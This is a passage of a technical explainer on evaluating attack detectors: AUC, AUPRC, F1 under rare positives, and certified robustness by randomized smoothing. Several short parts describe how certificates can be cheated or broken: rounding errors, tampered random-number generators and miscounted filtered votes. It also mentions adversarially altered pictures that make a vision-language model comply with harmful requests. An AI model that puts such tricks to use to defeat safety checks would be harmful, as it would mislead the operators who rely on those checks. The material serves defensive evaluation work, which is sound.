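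TPR at a fixed FPR is simpler still. At 1% FPR, it is 75% for detector A and 54% for detector X. It shows the operator directly what share of positives a detector catches at a given false positive rate, but it is noisier than AUC because it depends on the few highest-scoring negatives.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that partial AUC has no basis in decision theory, because the tolerable level of one error rate depends on the prevalence and on the other error rate. This is a good objection to a limit chosen by convention, such as 5% for every application. It is weaker when an operator derives the limit from an alarm budget, because that calculation already includes the number of negatives.

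Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, measured how much the choice of summary measure matters. An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs look like and gives high scores to unusual ones. The researchers turned 36 public data sets into 172 detection tasks and trained four well-known types of anomaly detector with various settings, repeating each experiment on ten random splits of the data. They then picked the detector that did best on one measure and calculated how far it fell short of the best available result on a second measure. They picked detectors using the test data itself, so that the shortfall would come only from the mismatch between the two measures.

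| Measure used to choose the detector | Loss in TPR at 1% FPR, clean training data | Loss in TPR at 1% FPR, 5% anomalies in training data | Average loss over the other measures, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 2.4% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Partial AUC up to 5% FPR | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

Škvára and colleagues recommend the partial AUC up to an FPR of 5%, which worked well even when the application required an FPR of 1%. They also conclude that AUC was the worst of the measures that matter in practice, but their figures support this only in part. Choosing a detector by AUC led to larger losses than choosing by TPR at 5% FPR when the training data contained 5% anomalies, but to smaller losses when the training data was clean. A single point on the curve can therefore be a worse guide than the whole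 area if the point is poorly chosen.

The average loss from using AUC was modest, and most measures ranked the four detector types in much the same order, so curves that cross as badly as those of detectors A and X may be uncommon. But the study did not test FPRs below 1%, and the same paper reports that antivirus engines tolerate an FPR of about 0.01% or less.

Testing on the wrong anomalies was a bigger danger. On recordings of fetal heart rate, one detector had an AUC of 0.87 for one class of anomaly and 0.02 for another. With a different setting, the same type of detector had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.99. Anyone who tested only on the first class would have chosen the first setting, which ranked almost every anomaly of the second class as less anomalous than the normal recordings.

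### Precision-recall curves and rare positives

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. The area under it, AUPRC, is usually estimated by averaging the precision at each positive in the ranking. For the ten inputs above, this is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57)/4 ≈ 0.83. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC has no fixed baseline like AUC's 0.5.

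Detector A's AUPRC is about 0.98 on balanced data, 0.68 at 1% prevalence and 0.38 at 0.1%. Detector X's AUPRC is also 0.98 on balanced data, but only 0.05 at 0.1% prevalence. AUPRC therefore shows a difference between the detectors that AUC does not show, but only when the test set has a realistic prevalence.

Results like this have led many researchers to prefer AUPRC whenever positives are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* supports precision-recall plots with simulations and a survey of published studies. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance, because many false alarms may produce only a small FPR.

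*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this reasoning. It proves that AUC equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. AUPRC equals one minus the average share of alarms that are false, over the same thresholds. That share is the FPR times the proportion of inputs that are negative, divided by the proportion flagged. Because few inputs are flagged at high thresholds, AUPRC gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking, while AUC weights all errors equally.

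For example, two neighbouring pairs among the ten inputs are in the wrong order. The negative at 0.84 ranks just above the positive at 0.78, and the negative at 0.55 just above the positive at 0.40. Swapping either pair raises AUC from 0.833 to 0.875. Swapping the upper pair raises AUPRC from 0.83 to 0.89, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and people will check only the highest-scoring items. They recommend AUC when misses do serious harm, or when nobody yet knows how the detector will be used. They also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make that claim.

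They also found that AUPRC can favour one group of inputs over another. In a simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Each step generated 15 random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best one. Selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking in the first group and worsened it in the second, while selecting by AUC improved both. On real data the effect was mild, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A detector that covers several kinds of traffic could have the same problem if attacks are much rarer in some kinds than in others.

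The rarity of positives still matters indirectly, because it changes which part of the ROC curve is useful. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold that minimizes expected harm for detector A has an FPR of 51% on balanced data but 1.2% at a prevalence of 0.1%. When the relative harm of misses and false alarms is fixed, rare positives make a low FPR preferable, and AUC is least informative in that range. Partial AUC or TPR at the chosen FPR measures performance there without depending on the prevalence of the test set.

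The kind of negatives in the test set matters for AUC as well. Suppose someone enlarges the set of ten inputs to four positives and 60 negatives, in one of two ways:

| Test set | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original 4 positives and 6 negatives | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ten copies of each negative | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 54 extra negatives, all scoring 0 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Copying the negatives changes only the prevalence, so AUC stays the same and AUPRC falls. Adding very easy negatives raises AUC to 0.98, although the detector still makes the same mistakes. AUC is independent of prevalence only if the extra negatives are as hard as the old ones. A high AUC on a test set full of easy negatives is weak evidence that a detector can handle hard ones.

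### The case for AUC

AUC needs no threshold, so researchers can compare detectors before anyone has set an alarm budget. It also allows comparisons between test sets with different prevalences, provided the inputs within each class are similar. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers 1,000 times at each of three prevalences. Each classifier's typical AUC stayed constant, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it did not remove the dependence on prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) gives an example of two classifiers whose order by AUPRC reverses when the prevalence changes.

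*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains how to predict the precision-recall curve for any prevalence from the measured TPR and FPR. A reader who has the ROC curve can therefore calculate the precision to expect at the prevalence in their own inputs. The AUC alone isn't enough for this, as detectors A and X show.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend always reporting AUC and see no reason to call it misleading when positives are rare. In their view, it measures how well the scores separate the two classes and was never meant to include misclassification costs. They add that no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), a reply to a critique of AUC, similarly argues that many of the critique's concerns would apply to any metric.

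AUC is also often steadier than TPR at a low FPR because it uses every score. In Deng's inspection task, AUC hardly changed between splits of the data, while TPR almost doubled. For certified detectors, we can also compute a guaranteed AUC, a lower bound that holds under attack. These are good reasons to use AUC as a first measure of ranking quality, but it isn't enough on its own. In the hijacked-agent study, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised 12 false alerts for every true one.

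### F1 and prevalence

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is always closer to the smaller of the two than the ordinary average is. In terms of counts, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Since TP + FN is the number of positives, dividing everything by the total number of inputs gives

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR + π),

where π is the prevalence. The same detector at the same threshold therefore has a different F1 on every test set with a different prevalence. At an FPR of 1%, detector A has an F1 of 0.85 on balanced data, 0.55 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.13 at 0.1%.

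An F1 score is hard to interpret without the F1 of a detector that flags everything as a baseline. Such a detector has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), where π is the prevalence. That is 0.67 on balanced data, which might look respectable in a results table, and 0.95 at a prevalence of 90%.

Such differences in prevalence are common. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists widely used test sets in which anomalies make up from 0.19% to 90% of the data. In one collection of industrial photographs, 73% of the test pictures show a defect, but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective. Flagging every picture would give an F1 of 0.84, while flagging every pixel would give 0.06.

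F1 also leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which class counts as positive. In the first example of 1,000 inputs, with 93 true positives, 60 false positives and 7 false negatives, F1 is 0.74. If the harmless inputs counted as positive instead, the same decisions would have an F1 of 0.96.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Many papers report the highest F1 that a detector can reach at any threshold. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if the score is a calibrated probability, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of inputs with a score of 0.3 are positives.

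F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of alarms and positives. Flagging one more input, with probability q of being positive, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2q is greater than the current F1, so flagging more inputs raises F1 until q falls to F1/2. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

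For detector A, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Prevalence | F1 if everything is flagged | F1 at 1% FPR | Highest F1 | Threshold z for highest F1 | Probability of being positive at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.93 | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.85 | 0.21 |

Whether flagging an input helps maximise F1 can therefore depend on the other inputs in the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an input has a 10% chance of being positive. If that is the highest chance in its batch, maximising F1 means flagging it. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3, so the same input isn't flagged.

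Under the rule, a detector that cannot distinguish the classes and gives every input the same score also maximises expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds however rare the positives are. They met this problem while assigning 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. When a rare label had no features that helped predict it, maximising the F1 averaged over labels meant assigning that label very often.

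The threshold that maximises F1 is at probability F1/2, which minimises expected harm if a miss is 2/F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. For detector A, this ratio is about 1.1 on balanced data, 2.2 at a prevalence of 1% and 3.9 at 0.1%. By comparison, the threshold for a 1% FPR minimises expected harm at 0.1% prevalence if a miss is about 84 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio implied by maximising F1 also rises as the detector gets worse, although the harm done by a missed attack doesn't depend on which detector missed it. If two detectors are each compared at their highest F1, their thresholds usually reflect different ratios.

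Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of their main criteria. The first is that incorrect probabilities should never score better on average than the correct ones. The second is that a measure should either ignore the consequences of errors or weigh them properly. They say F1 meets the first criterion when the threshold equals the prevalence, but this conflicts with the half-F1 rule. At a prevalence of 1%, detector A has an F1 of 0.22 with a probability threshold of 1%. Distorting the probabilities so that the effective threshold becomes 32% would raise its F1 to 0.63.

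## Computing a certified radius by randomized smoothing

Error rates, AUC and F1 describe a detector's decisions on unaltered inputs. To account for attacks, the operator also needs the certified radius of each decision. At a given threshold, a smoothed detector's radius depends only on the noise level σ and the vote share p. The formula is simplest under majority voting, where the threshold is 1/2, and a different threshold changes the radius.

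### The smoothing theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem for Gaussian noise. Suppose the base detector gives a verdict, either "alarm" or "no alarm", to noisy copies of an input x with probability p_A, and p_A is above 1/2. The majority vote then gives the same verdict to x + δ for every change δ with

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

p_A is the vote share p when the detector raises an alarm and 1 − p when it does not. With the transformed score z = Φ⁻¹(p), both cases give R = σ|z|. Detector A's middle positive has z = 1.5, so its radius is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. A positive with z = −0.5 is a missed attack, and its radius of 0.125 guarantees only that the detector will still miss it after small changes.

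The theorem makes no assumption about the base detector, which can even be a commercial service that the operator can only query.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The operator knows only p_A, so the proof has to cover every base detector with that value. For a given change δ, it looks for the one that loses the most votes when the cloud of noisy copies moves from x to x + δ. At any point y, the ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's is

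exp( δ·(y − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far y lies in the direction of δ. Points ahead of x become more likely after the move, and points behind it become less likely. The worst base detector therefore returns the verdict only for the points furthest back, which lose the most probability. These points form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other base detector with the same p_A returns the verdict for some points further forward, so it keeps at least as many votes. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, makes this argument exact.

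The radius follows from a one-dimensional calculation. Let t be a copy's distance from x in the direction of δ, in units of σ. Before the move, t has a standard normal distribution, so the half-space with probability p_A is t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p_A). The move raises the mean of t to ‖δ‖/σ, and the probability of the half-space falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

Under an attack δ, the vote share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For detector A's middle positive, with σ = 0.25, an attack of length 0.2 can lower the vote share from 0.933 to no less than Φ(1.5 − 0.8) = 0.758. An attack of length 0.375 could lower it to 0.5. The transformed score z, which is Φ⁻¹ of the vote share, changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

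The half-space is a possible base detector, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone. If the base detector is linear, the true decision boundary lies exactly at the certified radius. Neural networks have more complicated boundaries, and the true safe distance around an input may be larger than the certified radius.

### The certification algorithm

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the operator estimates it by sampling. The operator chooses the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and N, and an error allowance α. Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The algorithm has four steps:

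1. Run the base detector on n₀ noisy copies of the input and take the majority verdict as the candidate.
2. Run it on N fresh copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Compute p_low, a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true vote probability.
4. If p_low is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must be fresh because a verdict can win the first vote partly by chance. If the true vote share were exactly 1/2 and the same batch were used both to choose the candidate and to bound its vote share, either verdict could win by chance, and the probability of a false certificate could reach 2α. With two batches, this probability is at most α. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm because the candidate will usually get less than half of the second vote, and the algorithm will then abstain.

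Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes out of N is exactly α. At any smaller p, that chance is below α. Sun and colleagues, who certify a picture matcher in the same two-batch way, compute the bound as the α quantile of a Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution, which most statistical software can calculate.

Suppose the candidate class is "alarm" and the detector assigns 990 of 1,000 fresh noisy copies to it. With α = 0.001, the lower bound p_low is about 0.976. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_low) ≈ 0.25 × 1.98 ≈ 0.49. Using the raw share of 0.99 would give 0.58, but without any guarantee, because the true share could easily be lower than 0.99.

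If only 540 of the 1,000 copies had voted for an alarm, p_low would be about 0.49 and the algorithm would abstain. At this α, the algorithm certifies a verdict only if at least 550 copies vote for it.

The theorem protects the verdict of an unlimited vote, but an attacker can exploit the limits of a real vote. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly shorter than R can bring the vote share so close to 1/2 that a limited vote usually ends in an abstention. An operator who lets undecided inputs through should therefore quote a smaller radius. Since Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25, subtracting 0.25σ from the radius keeps the vote share at about 0.6 or higher. At a share of 0.6, the verdict gets at least 550 votes in a fresh vote of 1,000 copies more than 99.9% of the time. In the example, the smaller radius is 1.73σ, or 0.43.

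### The radius ceiling

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all N copies vote the same way, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the p for which pᴺ = α, so p_low = α^(1/N). The largest radius the procedure can issue is therefore

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

The table gives this radius ceiling for α = 0.001, together with the radius for an input on which 99% of the copies agree.

| Copies N | Radius with 99% of votes | Radius ceiling (all votes) | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
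|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.60σ | 1.83σ | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 2.33σ | none | none |

The ceiling on the certified radius rises very slowly with the number of copies. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises it by 55%. A ceiling of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and one of 5σ takes about 24 million. For an input where 99% of the votes agree, most of the gain in radius comes within the first 10,000 copies.

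A certified radius at the ceiling reflects the sampling budget as much as the detector. Two detectors with unanimous votes get the same radius at the same σ and N, even if one is far more stable than the other. The median radius has the same limitation when many inputs in a test set are at the ceiling.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed vote share, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also lowers the vote shares. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at four noise levels with 100,000 copies each. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of pictures classified correctly with a radius of at least r.

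| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 46.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 41.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 31.6% | 27.8% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The share of pictures certified at a given radius drops suddenly to zero because the certified radius has a ceiling. At σ = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.95, so no picture has a radius of 1.0, although 46.6% have a radius of at least 0.75.

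The best σ depends on the largest attack in the threat model. Of the four values, σ = 0.25 is best for changes up to 0.5, and σ = 0.5 is best for changes up to 1.0. A sensible choice is the smallest σ whose ceiling is comfortably above the required radius. With only 1,000 copies, the ceiling at σ = 0.25 is 0.62, so certifying an input at a radius of 0.5 would need about 99% of the votes.

The operator must fix σ in advance and use it for every input. The proof compares two noise distributions with the same σ, so it does not apply to a detector that picks a different σ for each input.

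Classifiers can tolerate more noise in large pictures than in small ones. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture whose noise has a quarter of the standard deviation, so a classifier for the larger picture can in principle handle four times the σ and have a certified radius four times as large. But the same visible change also has four times the l2 length in the larger picture, because it covers 16 times as many pixels. Radii for pictures of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

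### Training the base detector on noise

The theorem holds for any base detector, but the radius is useful only if the base detector classifies noisy inputs correctly. Almost every noisy copy lies far from the original input. A network trained only on clean pictures has had no examples like these copies, so there is no reason to expect it to label them correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on pictures with the same Gaussian noise that they later used for voting.

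*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares smoothed networks trained with and without noise at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0 was 8.4% without noise training, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 63.4% with it. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

An operator who can't retrain the detector can put a denoiser in front of it, a separate model that removes noise from each copy. The base detector is then the denoiser and the original model together, and the theorem applies to the pair. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 51.6% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 for a large image model behind such a denoiser.

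### What the error allowance covers

The allowance α applies to one run of the algorithm on one input. With α = 0.001, each certified radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being larger than the true vote share supports. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures at this level, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 39%. A detector that certifies 100,000 inputs a day at the same level could issue up to 100 false certificates a day on average.

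A certificate is false in this sense if, by chance, the samples give a larger radius than the theorem allows. There may still be no attack inside that radius.

Using a smaller α lowers the maximum certifiable radius only slightly. To be 99.9% sure that all 500 certificates are valid, the operator divides α by 500. This lowers the maximum from 3.81σ to 3.65σ with 100,000 copies, and from 2.46σ to 2.23σ with 1,000.

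If each run has an error probability of up to 0.1%, certifying the same input ten times and keeping the largest radius raises that limit to 1%. Sampling until the bound looks good enough also raises the error probability, unless the bound is designed for that kind of stopping.

Voráček and Hein save time by generating one set of noise patterns and reusing it for the whole test set. Each certificate still has the stated error probability, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of patterns could make many certificates wrong. Reuse is also risky in live operation, where an attacker who learned the patterns could design an input to win the vote under those patterns.

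A detector with two verdicts needs only one confidence bound, because the two vote shares add up to 1. A detector with more verdicts, such as one that names the family of a malicious program, can also bound the share p_B of the runner-up and use

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Combining a lower bound on the leading verdict's probability with an upper bound on the runner-up's can give a positive radius even when no verdict has a majority. With bounds of 0.45 and 0.20, the radius is 0.36σ. But both bounds have to hold at the same time. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the common practice of allowing each bound an error probability of α/2. Dividing α by the number of possible verdicts is valid because it covers every verdict that could be the leader or the runner-up.

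### Invalid certificates

A certificate is valid only if the program that computes it meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes, for instance, that the base detector treats each copy separately. A base detector whose output depends on earlier queries could vote one way during certification and another way afterwards.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and Voráček and Hein show that the resulting rounding errors can break the guarantee completely. In their simplest example, the input is a single number. The base detector subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds 210/255 back, and flags the input if the result exactly equals the original. In exact arithmetic the result would always match, but on a computer rounding sometimes changes the last digit. Practically all noisy copies of 210/255 are flagged, because the computer produced them by adding noise to 210/255, but only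 46% of the noisy copies of 0 are. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard algorithm certifies the alarm at 210/255 out to a radius of 1.9. This certificate is wrong, because the input 0 is only 0.82 away and its majority verdict is "no alarm".

The proof fails after rounding because it relies on the two clouds of noisy copies overlapping. A rounded noisy copy of one pixel value has up to a 99% chance of also being a possible copy of a nearby value. The chance that this holds for all of 1,536 pixel values is about 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or 2 in 10 million. The votes at one picture then carry almost no information about the votes at its neighbour. Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on all of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, although each picture had a successful attack at a distance of 1 or less.

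The remedy is to draw the noisy pixel values directly from a list of whole numbers with the correct probabilities, so that nothing is rounded after the noise is added. With reused noise, this increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 picture from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. On ordinary classifiers, the sound and unsound methods gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when the person who built the detector wants to cheat a certification test, but the remedy adds so little time that it is worth using anyway.

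*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents similar counterexamples for certificates based on a bound on how fast a network's output can change. For naturally trained networks in standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, the rounding errors were very small, and most certificates had more than enough slack to absorb them.

The theorem also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, so a weak random number generator can make the certified radius wrong. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, by changing one bit in every 64. This made the algorithm overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the randomness tests that NIST recommends. Such an attacker needs access to the operator's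 software, so the remedy is to control where the generator comes from rather than rely on standard randomness tests alone.

Some smoothed classifiers discard noisy copies on which the base model is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Computing the radius from the share of surviving votes is a mistake, because the share of copies that survive can itself change as the attacker moves the input. The theorem uses the probability that a copy both survives and votes for a given class. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 copies survive, with 4,500 voting for an alarm and 500 for no alarm. Ignoring sampling error, the alarm's 90% share of the surviving votes would give a radius of 1.28σ. The correct probabilities are 0.45 for an alarm and 0.05 for no alarm, for which the runner-up formula gives 0.76σ.

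Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found this error in AuditVotes, a published smoothing method with a released CIFAR-10 model. They recertified the model on all 10,000 test images, using σ = 0.25 and a filter that kept only copies with a confidence above 0.9. About half of the copies passed the filter.

| Calculation | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
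|---|---|
| Votes divided by surviving copies (invalid) | 60.07% |
| Votes divided by all copies (valid) | 32.02% |
| No filter, ordinary smoothing (valid) | 39.17% |

The apparent gain from filtering was an artefact of the formula. A valid calculation gave lower certified accuracy with the filter than without it.

Stated radii can be correct even when the proof behind them is invalid, so Khilji and colleagues also searched for attacks on 128 pictures chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 of them, they confirmed with fresh samples that the verdict changed at 86% to 99% of the stated radius. More of the 128 could have false certificates, because a failed search does not rule out an attack.

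The valid calculation needs no extra runs of the model because it uses the same votes with a different denominator. A reader can check for this mistake by seeing whether the total still includes the discarded copies.

### Reducing the cost

Using 100,000 copies per picture on one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures at that speed takes more than 1,500 hours.

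Classifying an input without computing a radius takes far less computation. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies. The classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An operator can therefore certify a test set once and use fewer copies per input in daily operation.

**Fewer copies.** Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive a rule for how the average radius shrinks with the number of copies. Compared with an unlimited vote, the radius from N copies is about

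1 − 1.64 c/√N,

where c is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The rule assumes that nearly all inputs have vote shares above 0.7. It predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000.

The rule was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. An attacker can alter a picture so that the model complies with a harmful request, so the test used many noisy copies of the picture, and a second language model judged whether the answer to each was harmful. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and 50% of that from 10,000. Certification took 2.8 seconds instead of 38 on four graphics cards. Losing half the radius is a large loss if the threat model requires a particular distance, although the paper describes the loss from using far fewer samples as minimal.

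Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid as long as the judging model's error rate is below one half. Their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. If it mistook 30% of harmful answers for harmless ones and never made the opposite mistake, a model whose answers are harmless 40% of the time would appear to be harmless 58% of the time, and the certificate would be for a verdict of "harmless" even though most of the answers are harmful.

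Often the operator only needs to know whether the radius reaches a required value. A confidence sequence is a bound that remains valid however often the operator checks it, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that this method took an average of 531 noisy copies to decide whether a CIFAR-10 picture reached a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. For a radius of 2, it took 2,130 copies instead of 4,623. The error allowance still applies to each input, so stopping early does not weaken the guarantee.

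**Learning the radius.** Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input. They run the full vote on a separate calibration set, measure how much the network overestimates, and subtract a fixed margin from every prediction. One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs of the base model. On four image datasets, the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary smoothing. Training takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

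However, the guarantee is much weaker. The main comparison allows a total error of 25% for both methods, while 0.1% is usual for smoothing. That error rate is also an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration set, so it does not apply to inputs that an attacker has altered. The predicting network is not smoothed, so an attacker might fool it directly.

**Approving with one copy.** Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their method, ProxC, to cover altered inputs as well. It takes a majority vote of 50 noisy copies for the verdict, then approves the verdict as robust if the model's confidence on one more copy exceeds a limit. They set the limit on a few hundred unlabelled inputs, using the full certificate to see which are not provably robust. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this cut model runs per picture from 2,000 to 51, and the share of pictures certified fell from 70% to 56%.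 Sending the rejected pictures to the full certificate raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 runs per picture.

ProxC guarantees that at most 5% of inputs, on average, get an approval after an attack has changed their verdict. For this guarantee to hold under attack, the smoothing theorem requires a stricter limit on clean inputs. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the limit is Φ(−1.645 − 0.28), or 2.7%. At radius 0.5, the limit is 0.4%, and the share certified was only 29%, compared with 55% for the full certificate. At radius 0.75, the limit is below 0.1%, which is too low to verify with a few hundred calibration inputs.

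An error rate averaged over all inputs poorly suits a detector of rare attacks. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks, a method could stay within a 5% error allowance even if every approval of an attack were false. An operator who uses ProxC or a learned radius should calibrate it separately on positives.

Lin and colleagues replace the vote over noisy runs with a mathematical approximation of the distribution of the network's outputs. For a network trained without noise, they report a certified accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0, in 0.7 seconds per picture instead of 9.8. But when they counted real votes for the same kind of network, they found only 8.4%. The approximation is evidently far from the true vote shares in this case, and the confidence bound covers only samples drawn from the approximation, so the resulting radii are not guarantees for the smoothed classifier.

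## How the decision threshold changes the certified radius

The formula R = σ|z| holds only for a majority vote, which produces too many false alarms for most operators. Under majority voting, detector A raises 6,670 false alarms a day, so its operator needs a higher threshold to bring them down to 1,000. The higher threshold also shortens the certified radius of every attack that the detector still catches.

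### The radius at any threshold

Let t be the threshold on the vote share p. A change of length r moves the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, so the verdict can't flip until r is long enough to carry the score to Φ⁻¹(t). A flagged input, with p above t, has the certified radius

R = σ [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) ],

and a cleared input, with p below t, has

R = σ [ Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(p) ].

At t = 1/2, Φ⁻¹(t) is zero and both formulas reduce to σ|z|. The table shows how lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 affects three inputs to a detector with σ = 0.5.

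| Vote share | Verdict and radius at t = 0.5 | Verdict and radius at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | alarm, 0.64 | alarm, 1.28 |
| 0.20 | no alarm, 0.42 | alarm, 0.22 |
| 0.05 | no alarm, 0.82 | no alarm, 0.18 |

The certified radius grows by 0.64 for the first input and shrinks by 0.64 for the third. Every radius changes by σ times the distance the threshold moves on the z scale, so any threshold change that increases the radius for alarms reduces it for clearances by the same amount.

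With a limited number of copies, the operator uses a lower confidence bound on p in the formula for flagged inputs and an upper bound in the formula for cleared inputs. The radius ceiling also depends on the threshold. For a flagged input it is σ[Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) − Φ⁻¹(t)], which falls as t rises.

Detector A, with σ = 0.25, has these radii at three of its thresholds:

| Threshold | Middle positive | Middle negative | Ceiling for alarms, 1,000 copies |
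|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, z = 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.62 |
| FPR 1%, z = 0.826 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
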